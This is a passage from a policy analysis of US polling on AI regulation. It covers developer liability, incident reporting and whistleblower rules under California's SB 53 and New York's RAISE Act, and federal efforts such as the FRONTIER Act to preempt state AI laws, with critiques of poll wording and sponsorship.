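The main case against broad liability is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to control. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared models to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that a motor maker can't guarantee that nobody will build the bomb, so holding the maker liable for it would put the maker in an impossible position. The Argument discusses his objection in connection with SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have let the state sue developers whose lack of reasonable care caused harm.

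The Argument replies that a chatbot is much less like a motor than Ng suggests. Its developer makes thousands of decisions about how it should behave, and most people use it through a website or app that the developer controls, so the company can change the product when it learns of a danger. The magazine accepts that responsibility may shift when a user retrains a model on their own computer to misuse it, which is important for models that anyone can download and modify.

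The electric motor example is also a stronger argument against strict liability than against negligence. Under a negligence standard, a company has to take reasonable care but doesn't have to guarantee that nobody will misuse its product. It does need to know what counts as reasonable care, and AI companies have complained that no agreed standard exists. The Argument answers that the threat of lawsuits would give them a reason to agree on one.

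Broad liability might lead even a careful company to withdraw a useful service. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice helps many more people than it harms. Its developer could owe large sums to those harmed but receive only a subscription fee from those helped, so refusing medical questions might be cheapest. The Argument, which otherwise favors liability, raises the same concern because chatbots have saved lives by telling people to go to the emergency room.

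Insurance could reduce the problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 1944 opinion by Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court, who reasoned that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. Insurance works best for frequent, fairly small losses. Damages from a catastrophe could exceed both the coverage and the developer's ability to pay, and small companies might struggle to afford coverage.

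Polls have barely tested this argument. The Future of Life Institute's respondents read that sweeping liability would discourage new products, and 72% still preferred broad responsibility, but the warning was abstract. In The Argument's poll, 75% backed professional standards for medical advice, but respondents were not asked to consider what they might lose. Some might answer differently if those standards meant their chatbot would stop answering medical questions.

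## Incident reporting, disclosure and whistleblower protection

Victims can sue an AI company only if they find out what went wrong, and often only its employees know. More of this information would come out if companies had to report serious incidents to a government body, publish their safety plans or test results, give regulators information about a model's training on request, and refrain from punishing employees who report dangers. In the polls that cover these four duties, large majorities support each one and few people are opposed.

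### What California and New York require

California's 2025 law SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people could soon die or suffer serious injury. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that developers must publish a summary of a new model's features and risks before deploying it. Large developers must also publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk and review them every year.

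California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their own risk assessments, which is the closest it comes to giving regulators a general right to training information on request. It also exempts incident reports from public records requests.

The whistleblower rules cover only frontier developers' employees who report a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

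New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an AI-written article.

State polls usually describe such laws as covering "the largest AI companies". Respondents probably think of four or five famous companies, but in January 2026 LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer under SB 53.

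### Incident reporting

Few polls ask about incident reporting by name, and no national poll seems to have asked about it separately. The best evidence comes from Massachusetts, where legislators were considering rules much like California's. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) covered 1,264 registered voters from the state voter file between June 23 and July 1, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, paid for the poll. The company has long supported stronger government oversight than many of its competitors do, according to the Boston broadcaster GBH.

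The table shows seven of the nine rules in the poll, plus a proposed state fund for AI companies and research. The totals for the rules come from MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026).

| Proposal | Strongly support | All support | Oppose | Don't know or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report urgent problems within 24 hours if people could soon be killed or seriously hurt | 79% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
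| Protect employees who report serious safety problems | 74% | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| Update the safety plan every year | 68% | 87% | 6% | 7% |
| Tell the Attorney General about serious safety problems within 15 days | 68% | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| Publicly explain how the company handles major risks | 66% | 86% | 8% | 7% |
| Publicly explain major changes to the safety plan | 64% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | 56% | 77% | 11% | 12% |
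| State AI innovation fund | 24% | 50% | 31% | 18% |

Five percent opposed requiring a report within 24 hours even when lives were at risk. Most of them probably oppose any regulation of AI or answered carelessly, rather than objecting to that particular rule. Opposition to the 15-day report was only about two points higher, which leaves very few voters who object specifically to incident reporting.

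Voters also seem fairly relaxed about who receives the reports. Sending them to the Attorney General had 86% support, even though only 33% wanted the Attorney General to be mainly responsible for enforcing the new rules, compared with 39% who preferred a separate agency or commission.

The questionnaire probably raised support somewhat by asking voters, before they saw any of the proposed rules, how likely it was that unregulated AI would create serious risks such as nuclear harms and large-scale cyberattacks. The poll also found that 81% of voters had heard "not very much" or "nothing at all" about the state's efforts, so most of the answers are first reactions, given before voters had heard any campaign against the rules.

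In *How Massachusetts Sees AI*, Koczela (2026) reports that strong support for the nine rules averaged 68% overall, with 75% among Democrats, 71% among independents and others, and 56% among Republicans. GBH mistakenly reported the Republican figure as average support across all respondents.

Massachusetts has many more Democrats than Republicans, but this hardly affects the result. If the three groups had the same shares as in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 national sample, average strong support would be about 67%. The calculation assumes that Massachusetts Republicans think like Republicans elsewhere, which may not be true.

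### Polls on SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In another question, MassINC Polling Group told voters that states including New York and California had adopted rules requiring the largest companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. 79% supported similar requirements in Massachusetts and 12% opposed them. This is the clearest measure of opinion on the requirements the two laws share, though it comes from a third state.

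No public poll of Californians seems to name SB 53. The closest is *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026), for which Public Policy Polling surveyed 866 likely primary voters in one congressional district on May 14 and 15. The poll was done for the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, and 55% of respondents had voted for Trump. Fifty-six percent wanted Congress to keep California's laws against AI's "most dangerous harms", 16% wanted them weakened and 29% were unsure.

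The question was heavily loaded. Voters read that a bill by their congressman, Jay Obernolte, would "weaken or water down" laws that protect people from biological weapons and "massive loss to human life". Given that wording, 56% support for keeping the laws is surprisingly low, although the figure was 78% among those who took a side. Many voters may have been reluctant to judge laws they had never heard of, and some may have trusted Obernolte, whom 42% viewed favorably and 29% unfavorably.

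The sponsor commissioned a similar poll in Democrat Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 63% of 637 likely voters there opposed weakening existing laws on catastrophic risk.

In a statewide survey of Californians by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 77% of respondents agreed that government should make AI companies run safety tests on their most powerful systems and submit a detailed plan to keep them from causing harm. This proposal is close to SB 53, though the survey didn't mention the bill. SB 53 requires companies to publish their plans, while the question left open whether the public would see them. The question also combined the plan with mandatory testing, which may have been the more popular part.

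Fifty-seven percent of all respondents strongly agreed, almost the same as the 56% of Massachusetts voters who strongly supported copying the New York and California rules.

Shelter (2025), in *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act*, reports that 84% of respondents supported the bill and 8% opposed it, with support at 87% among Democrats, 82% among Republicans and 71% among unaffiliated voters. Shelter's firm, Beacon Research, interviewed 1,002 registered voters online from May 15 to 20, 2025. The figures need caution because the article is sponsored content and doesn't give the question wording.

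Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Support was 84% overall, but 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. For these figures to be consistent, either more than half of the sample was Hispanic or voters of other races were much less supportive than these three groups.

Shelter describes a bill that required companies to test for catastrophic risks before release and to add reasonable safeguards if they found serious threats. Voters who liked the testing requirement could have supported the bill regardless of their views on its reporting rules, so the 84% figure is weak evidence of public support for incident reporting.

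### Test results and training information

Support for requiring publication of test results was highest in Verasight's June 2026 question, at 89%, with no "not sure" option offered. Fifty-five percent of respondents strongly supported the requirement, including 63% of adults aged 65 and older and 47% of those under 30. Older adults were also more likely to strongly support outside review, so the age gap probably reflects attitudes to AI rules in general more than attitudes to disclosure.

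The question didn't specify how much a company would have to publish. A short summary would satisfy some supporters, while others may want the full results. The question also didn't mention that publishing a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help someone else do the same.

Giving training information to regulators is less popular than publishing test results, though the polls differ too much for a direct comparison. In the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, 74% favored requiring companies to tell the government, if it asked, how they had trained AI that makes decisions about people's lives. Support was 72% in 2024, and the difference could be due to chance. The Program for Public Consultation found almost no difference between Republicans (77%) and Democrats (76%).

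Before saying whether they favored this duty, respondents considered the argument that it would be government overreach and violate companies' right to privacy. A majority found this argument convincing, so at least roughly a quarter of all respondents accepted the objection and still favored disclosure. A much larger majority found the opposing argument convincing, which was that the government needs the information to audit programs effectively and to check that companies did not collect their training data illegally.

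Support for this duty was 4 to 5 points lower than support for government tests and audits of the same programs. The privacy argument may have had some effect, or people may care more about what a program does than how a company made it.

### Whistleblower protection

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would protect employees of AI companies who report safety risks or legal violations to the government. It would also override non-disclosure agreements that keep employees from speaking out. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, has described it as stalled in committee.

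In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute gave likely voters arguments for and against a whistleblower protection bill. Supporters say employees are often the only people who know about safety problems firsthand, and current law leaves them open to retaliation. Opponents warn of costly legal disputes and of employees leaking company secrets "under the guise of safety concerns". Voters supported the bill by 69% to 14%, with 17% unsure.

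Support was 68% among Democrats, 70% among Republicans and 69% among independents. The question named a sponsor from each party, which might have prevented a partisan gap. But the names may have made little difference, since the institute's question about a testing bill named no sponsors and found equal support in both parties.

This bill would protect many more people than SB 53 does, because an employee would not need evidence of a possible catastrophe. In August 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,000 California voters about changes to SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded SB 53. *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* reports that voters rejected a proposal to narrow that bill's whistleblower protections.

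Much of this support probably has little to do with AI. The National Whistleblower Center cites a Marist poll in which 81% of likely voters backed stronger laws to protect employees who report corporate fraud. Whistleblower Network News' *Marist Survey Results* shows that Marist interviewed 723 likely voters in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Support for protecting AI employees in Massachusetts was only 7 points higher, at 88%.

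### Why so few people object

One reason may be that none of these duties stops a company from releasing whatever it likes. Verasight's survey offers a fair test of this explanation because its questions about disclosure and about a federal power to block releases were both short and mentioned no downsides. Opposition to blocking was nearly twice as high as opposition to disclosure, but 80% still supported blocking, so the absence of a ban seems to increase support only modestly.

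Respondents also distinguish between proposals rather than approving all of them. In Massachusetts, at least 85% of voters supported the reporting rules, but only 50% of the same voters favored the AI innovation fund and 31% opposed it. The Carnegie Endowment found a similar contrast in California, where only 45% supported a public computing cluster for AI research, which SB 53 also included. Both proposals would use public resources, while the cost of reporting falls on a few large companies.

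It is hard to tell whether opposition is low because pollsters seldom name drawbacks or because their questions are brief. Whistleblower protection is the best case to examine. In Massachusetts, MassINC Polling Group described it in 15 words, named no drawbacks, and found 6% opposed. In a national poll, the AI Policy Institute used more than 100 words, named two drawbacks, and found 14% opposed. Among people who took a side, support was 94% in the Massachusetts poll and 83% in the national one.

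The different party mix in Massachusetts is unlikely to explain that gap, because the parties agreed closely in the national poll. But the question that warned about lawsuits and leaks was also much longer and described a broader law. Any of these differences could have raised opposition.

The Massachusetts poll also shows that support can fall without any mention of costs. When one question covered both publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, 79% supported them, compared with about 86% for similar duties in separate, shorter questions. The same people answered all the questions, and the gap is too large to be chance. But anyone who disliked either duty had a reason to oppose the combined question, so its length may not have mattered. A one-line question that named a cost would help separate the effects of cost and length, but no pollster seems to have asked one about these duties.

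The polls also left out several of the industry's actual objections. Companies complained that SB 53 would make them file needless paperwork, reveal trade secrets and cope with a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The whistleblower and training-data questions included versions of the trade secrets argument, but the polls apparently left out the complaint about paperwork.

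People may also raise few objections because the subject isn't very important to them. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, told Transformer he doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risks would make the average American trust AI companies more. In Massachusetts, the pollster asked voters who were more concerned than excited about AI to describe their biggest worry in their own words. Job loss and the economy came up in 32% of answers, and a lack of regulation or ethics in 6%.

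## Polls on blocking state AI laws

The reporting duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exist only in state law, so Congress could end them by passing a preemption law. Republican leaders tried to pass one twice in 2025, first in a budget bill and then in a defense bill, and a bipartisan House bill took up the idea in 2026. Pollsters followed each attempt, and in the national polls 52% to 59% of voters opposed blocking state laws. Opponents clearly outnumbered supporters, but no national poll found opposition as high as the supermajority support that many safety rules get.

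All four groups that paid for these polls had already publicly opposed preemption. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, led a coalition of 77 organizations against the ten-year moratorium. Demand Progress led more than 250 groups against adding preemption to the defense bill, and the Tech Oversight Project led more than 40 that urged Representative Lori Trahan to reject a deal covering state laws. Scholars at the Institute for Family Studies had criticized the moratorium for leaving children unprotected. The sponsors decided what to ask and which results to announce, and two of them overstated their results in their announcements.

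### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a clause barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that differing state laws would hold back American companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that many separate state laws would be "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI" (Poynter, 2025). In a June 3 letter, 260 state lawmakers from both parties wrote that the moratorium would "wipe out" laws on consumer transparency, patient protection and other subjects.

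The polling firm Echelon Insights asked 1,022 voters about the clause that May. According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025), 59% opposed including it in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%.

The 59% is the better measure of opposition to the moratorium, because other questions in the same survey gave respondents a reason to object and got higher numbers. Seventy percent said Congress should not prohibit state regulation because doing so could roll back protections for children. Eighty-one percent agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Among Republicans, 78% agreed, so at least 9% of Republicans must have both agreed with that statement and supported the moratorium.

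Echelon also found that the clause made 52% of respondents less likely to support the budget bill and 15% more likely. This is weak evidence of how much voters cared about AI, because people who already disliked the bill for other reasons could easily choose "less likely".

In June, the Senate softened the clause so that states could keep regulating AI but would lose federal money for broadband and for adopting AI if they did. On June 18, YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation in Congress that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% were opposed (36% strongly), 18% were in favor (7% strongly) and 27% were unsure. The question was closer to the House version than to the one then before the Senate, and it gave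 no option to voters who would have accepted a funding penalty but not a ban.

Trump voters opposed the moratorium by 44% to 23% and Harris voters by 65% to 14%. According to the Institute for Family Studies, opposition was highest among voters under 35, at 70%, and fell to 45% among those 65 and over. The AI Policy Institute's question on mandatory testing found the reverse age pattern, with older voters far more favorable than younger ones. Younger voters may have been reacting more to a Republican Congress overriding the states than to AI itself. Or the age pattern on the moratorium may be partly chance, since it was much weaker when YouGov asked again five months later.

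On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium clause. Voters were more divided, with nearly one in five supporting the moratorium and more than a quarter having no view.

### The defense bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise showed interest in adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

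That month, YouGov asked voters about putting a measure to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" into a military spending bill. They opposed it by 57% to 19%, with 24% unsure. These totals are almost the same as June's, and the Institute for Family Studies concluded that voters had not changed their minds. But the question no longer mentioned ten years, and it now mentioned a military bill, which gave voters who dislike unrelated clauses in defense bills a reason to object even if they did not mind preemption. The two changes could have pushed responses in opposite directions and hidden a real shift in opinion.

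The institute's summary of the poll also claimed that majorities "across parties" rejected the idea, but opponents fell short of a majority among Trump voters, with 43% opposed, 25% in favor and 32% unsure. Among Harris voters, 70% were opposed and 14% in favor. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) described this as the institute's third poll confirming opposition to preemption. One of the three, from September, had asked whether Congress should put safer chatbots for children ahead of laws that advance and subsidize the AI industry, "such as preemption". Voters chose child safety by 9 to 1, but they could do so without having any opinion on state laws.

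Days later, on November 24 and 25, Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. Voters read that a bill in Congress would prevent states from passing their own AI laws, then chose between two statements. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) shows that 52% said states should be allowed to make their own laws, 35% said they should not, and 12% were unsure.

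The table gives the share against blocking state laws first and the share for it second.

| Poll | What voters judged | All voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Harris voters | Not sure (all voters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, May 2025 | Ten-year provision in the budget bill | 59% against | 50–31 | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Ten-year block by Congress | 55–18 | 44–23 | 65–14 | 27% |
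| YouGov, November 2025 | Block added to a military spending bill | 57–19 | 43–25 | 70–14 | 24% |
| Tavern Research, November 2025 | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 52–35 | 47–41 | 57–30 | 12% |

Support for blocking was 16 points higher in the Tavern poll than in YouGov's poll of the same month. Chance probably doesn't explain a gap that large unless YouGov's sample was very small, and the institute offers the methodology only on request. Opposition was only 5 points lower in the Tavern poll, so most of the difference came from a smaller unsure group. Voters without a strong view may have found it easier to agree that states "should not be allowed" to make AI laws than to endorse an act of Congress that "blocks" them.

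The earlier questions in the Tavern survey make its result more surprising. Voters had already been asked whether they trusted AI companies on safety (70% did not) and whether large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy (78% said yes), which should make people more protective of state laws. But the question immediately before was about minimum national safety standards, which 86% wanted, and it may have led some voters to think that national rules would be enough.

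### What happened when the question named the parties

Later in the same survey, Tavern described the defense bill dispute as a fight between the parties. Voters read that Democrats objected to "unrelated and unpopular provisions" in essential legislation. They also read that Republicans considered AI progress essential for national security and did not want Democrats to block a policy that would increase innovation and growth. Forty-eight percent favored keeping the measure out of the defense bill, 30% sided with the Republican argument, and 21% were unsure.

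The overall lead, 18 points, was almost identical to the 17 points in the earlier question. Underneath, the parties had moved apart.

| | States should make their own laws, minus should not | Keep the block out of the defense bill, minus don't block the policy |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | +17 | +18 |
| Democrats | +27 | +49 |
| Independents | +20 | +26 |
| Republicans | +6 | −12 |

Republicans favored preemption here and again later in the survey, when 46% preferred a single national standard that states could not add to and 38% preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed. Their opposition to blocking state laws therefore seems fairly soft. On the defense bill, they may have been following their party, or the national security argument may have persuaded them. Only a split-sample experiment could separate the two explanations. The wording also helped the Democrats by describing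 the provision as unpopular. The number of respondents had dropped from 2,257 to 1,842 by this point, presumably because some had quit the survey, so the two columns do not cover exactly the same voters.

Demand Progress used the survey to pressure Democratic leaders, announcing that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted those leaders to oppose a preemption bill. But the questionnaire shows that Tavern put this question only to respondents who had called themselves Democrats, so the 79% is not an estimate for independent voters. The "independents" must be people who identified as Democrats in one question and counted as independents on some other measure. Judging from the totals, there were probably fewer than 150 of them.

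For these respondents, the question also named Donald Trump and some Republicans as the bill's main sponsors. In the earlier version, which named nobody, 57% of Democrats had said states should be allowed to make their own laws. Trump's name may account for much of the rise to 70%, though the two questions also differed in what respondents were asked.

In a Demand Progress poll, 46% of voters said they would be less likely to back a member of Congress who supported a bill to block state AI laws, and 30% said they would be more likely. Republicans were almost evenly split, with 40% less likely and 35% more likely. As with the candidate questions on liability, these answers are weak evidence of how people would actually vote.

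Congress left the block on state AI laws out of the defense bill. Some Republicans had wanted a compromise that let states keep laws on fraud and child protection, according to the news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

### The executive order and the FRONTIER Act

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges to block it. States can also lose part of a federal broadband grant if their AI laws are "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome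 national standard".

Rep. Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat willing to work on a bill that preempted state laws. He eventually persuaded Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had convinced her that a bill was needed, LawAI reports. Their draft, released on June 4, 2026, would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Obernolte's summary, it applied to laws "specifically targeting" the development of AI models.

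Public Policy Polling had surveyed both members' districts for the Tech Oversight Project in May, before the draft was public. The margin of error was 3.3 points in Obernolte's district and 3.9 in Trahan's. Most voters opposed weakening state laws on catastrophic risk, and more opposed weakening laws on chatbots:

| | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose weakening laws on catastrophic risk | 56% | 63% |
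| Less likely to back a candidate who would weaken them | 43% | 58% |
| Oppose weakening state chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who would weaken them | 53% | 66% |

These voters were responding to critics' description of a bill whose text was not yet public. The Tech Oversight Project told reporters that Trahan was negotiating a "MAGA-blessed AI deal" that would ban state AI laws. After the draft was released, the group argued that technology companies could use its vague language to escape child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws by claiming that those laws regulate model development.

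That is a prediction about how courts would read the bill, and the bill's supporters dispute it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the draft would not override state chatbot laws. If so, the chatbot questions, which got the largest majorities in both districts, were about laws the bill would have left in place.

The two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the bill targets. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws.

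In exchange, the bill would create federal duties on the same three subjects. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could opt in to help enforce the rules. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The 80% who supported blocking in Verasight's survey might well welcome this power.

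### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute blocks state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress.

Trahan has already changed her position, calling in a new summary on November 19 for "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This would address much of the opposition in the polls, since almost every objection they recorded was to losing state protections. It would also give up much of what the bill's supporters wanted. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promised a uniform national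 standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, but floor preemption would still let states set different, stricter rules.

The executive branch is still trying to block state AI laws by other means. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

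States can also scale back their laws before any court rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and the privacy group said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast. None of the polls above included questions about the executive order, the lawsuits or the commission's statement, although these have been the main federal efforts against state laws since the defense bill.

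### What the word "block" leaves out

A supporter of preemption could fairly complain that YouGov's questions mentioned the policy's drawback and omitted its benefit. The phrase "block states from regulating" describes what voters would lose without giving the usual reason for preemption, which is to let companies follow one set of rules instead of dozens.

The complaint is weaker for the 2025 moratorium than for the 2026 bill. Supporters said federal rules would come eventually, but the moratorium contained none, as Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, pointed out at the time. For ten years, companies might have faced neither state nor federal rules written for AI. "Block" was a blunt but reasonably accurate description of that proposal. Some press descriptions were blunter, such as the headline *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation* (Rascius, 2025), which did not mention the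 states.

The FRONTIER Act differs from the moratorium because it pairs a limited block on state laws with federal duties that resemble the laws it displaces. A voter could consistently oppose the moratorium and support this bill, so the 55% and 57% figures from 2025 don't measure opposition to the 2026 bill.

Supporters of preemption have also chosen wording that favors their side. TechNet, a technology industry group, commissioned its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) two weeks before YouGov's June poll. In it, 71% of respondents preferred a single national policy to "50 individual states mandating their own". People who want a national policy may still object when Congress removes state laws without replacing them, so this figure and YouGov's can both be accurate.

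Even Tavern's question with arguments on both sides left out the case for uniform rules. The Republican argument was about innovation and national security, and the Democratic argument was mostly about what belongs in a defense bill. Voters never had to weigh the burden of complying with many different state laws against the protection those laws give, the tradeoff Congress has been debating.

A fairer poll on the FRONTIER Act would tell voters that the act would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk but require companies to follow federal ones. It would also give each side's arguments about this trade-off. It could then ask half the sample about a federal minimum that states could exceed and the other half about a uniform standard. The May district polls came too early to do this, and the earlier national polls were about different proposals.

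### Voters who had no opinion

In YouGov's polls, 27% of respondents were unsure in June and 24% in November. They could not have reversed the overall result. If every unsure voter in June had sided with the moratorium, 55% would still have opposed it.

Unsure respondents could have changed the result among Trump voters, a third of whom had no opinion in June. If that third had all supported the moratorium, it would have led by 56% to 44%. A campaign by Republican leaders might persuade many of them, and the shift in the Tavern survey gives some indication of what that could look like.

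The figures by income suggest the opposite possibility, that learning about the moratorium may have turned people against it. The Institute for Family Studies reports that support was between 18% and 20% in every income group, while opposition rose from 49% among voters with family incomes under $50,000 to 67% among those with at least $120,000. Nearly all of that difference comes from unsure voters, who made up roughly 32% of the lowest group and 14% of the highest. This explanation assumes that higher-income voters were more opposed because they had followed the news more closely. But income groups differ in many other ways, and the institute did not ask respondents what they had read.

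No poll sponsor appears to have measured how many people had heard of the moratorium. The Institute for Family Studies wrote that Americans "were unaware" of it when the House passed the budget bill, but gave no figure. Including a "not sure" option doesn't show how many people knew of the moratorium, because someone who first learns of a proposal from the poll question can still strongly oppose it.

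The closest evidence is on awareness of AI in general. In a University of Maryland survey that began four weeks after the Senate vote, 30% of adults had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 39% some, 22% a little and 9% nothing, according to the Program for Public Consultation. Only 17% of independents had heard a lot. Presumably far fewer people had followed one clause of a very long budget bill.

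## Federal or state lead

Most voters oppose stopping states from regulating AI, but far more Americans want the federal government to lead than want the states to. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults which of the two should "take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence". Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15% chose state governments and 33% were unsure.

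The two findings are compatible because one level of government can lead without acting alone. In a November 2025 survey by Tavern Research for Demand Progress, 86% of voters wanted minimum national safety standards and 52% said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, so at least 38% must have supported both.

### Annenberg's question

Among survey respondents who took a side, 78% chose the federal government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), gives only the 52% of all respondents who did, so readers could easily assume that the other 48% favored the states.

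The unsure group is unusually large. Only 1% of the same respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, though Annenberg may have displayed the "not sure" option differently on the two questions. Some people may also have been unsure because they wanted both levels involved equally, which was not an answer choice.

People who use AI more are more likely to want federal leadership. Among heavy users, 57% supported it, compared with 52% of light users and 38% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Of the non-users, 42% were unsure and only 20% chose the states.

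The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the question in the spring but not in its summer 2026 wave, according to its August report, so the survey can't show whether the preemption bills of June and July changed anyone's mind.

### Letting states regulate until Congress acts

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute gave likely voters three options. Half said states should be allowed to regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation", 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, and 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI. The table shows the results by party for this question and Annenberg's, using the party groups in Annenberg's August report.

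| | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annenberg, spring 2026** | | | | |
| Federal government should lead | 52% | 57% | 47% | 45% |
| State governments should lead | 15% | 15% | 15% | 17% |
| Not sure | 33% | 28% | 37% | 38% |
| **AI Policy Institute, June 2026** | | | | |
| States may regulate until Congress acts | 50% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| States may set their own rules | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
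| States may not regulate | 16% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 13% | 18% |

Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to favor state leadership, despite their party's traditional support for states' rights. They were less likely to choose the federal government, mainly because more of them were unsure.

The AI Policy Institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority, at least for now. A supporter of preemption could add the same 50% to the 16% and say that 66% would let state authority end once Congress acts. The second total is 70% among Democrats and 67% among Republicans.

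The institute also calls preemption the weakest proposal it tested, because only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. But that option included no federal law to replace the state rules. It was closer to the 2025 moratorium than to the 2026 bills, so the 16% is weak evidence of how much support those bills have.

The wording makes it hard to know what the 50% who chose this option wanted. "Until" suggests that state laws would lapse once Congress acted, but this wasn't explicit, and even a very weak federal law would count as "federal legislation". No option fit voters who wanted Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed, and many of them probably chose this one as the closest.

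In a May 2025 Echelon Insights poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, according to Common Sense Media, which gave no party figures for this answer. In the same poll, 59% opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, so at least 32% must have held both views. Wanting both levels to regulate doesn't show which respondents think should prevail when federal and state rules conflict.

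### Floors and ceilings

A federal law that sets a floor lets states be stricter but not more lenient, like the federal minimum wage. A ceiling stops states from being stricter than the federal rule. A uniform national standard is both a floor and a ceiling, so states can't be stricter or more lenient. If Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would remain in force under a floor but not under a ceiling.

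Bills in Congress also differ in this way. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would set a ceiling on the three subjects it covers. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill is closer to a floor because, under its terms, it should not be read as hindering states from passing stronger protections for children and consumers, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026).

When Tavern asked voters directly, 53% preferred a minimum federal standard that states could add to, 34% preferred a single national standard that states could not add to, and 13% were unsure. Democrats preferred the minimum standard by 61% to 24% and independents by 60% to 30%, while Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%.

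The 34% is almost the same as the 35% who said earlier in the survey that states should not be allowed to make their own AI laws. Offering a national standard in return apparently won few people over. The comparison is rough, though, because several questions in between had presented preemption as a fight between the parties, and about a third of the original respondents had dropped out by the later question.

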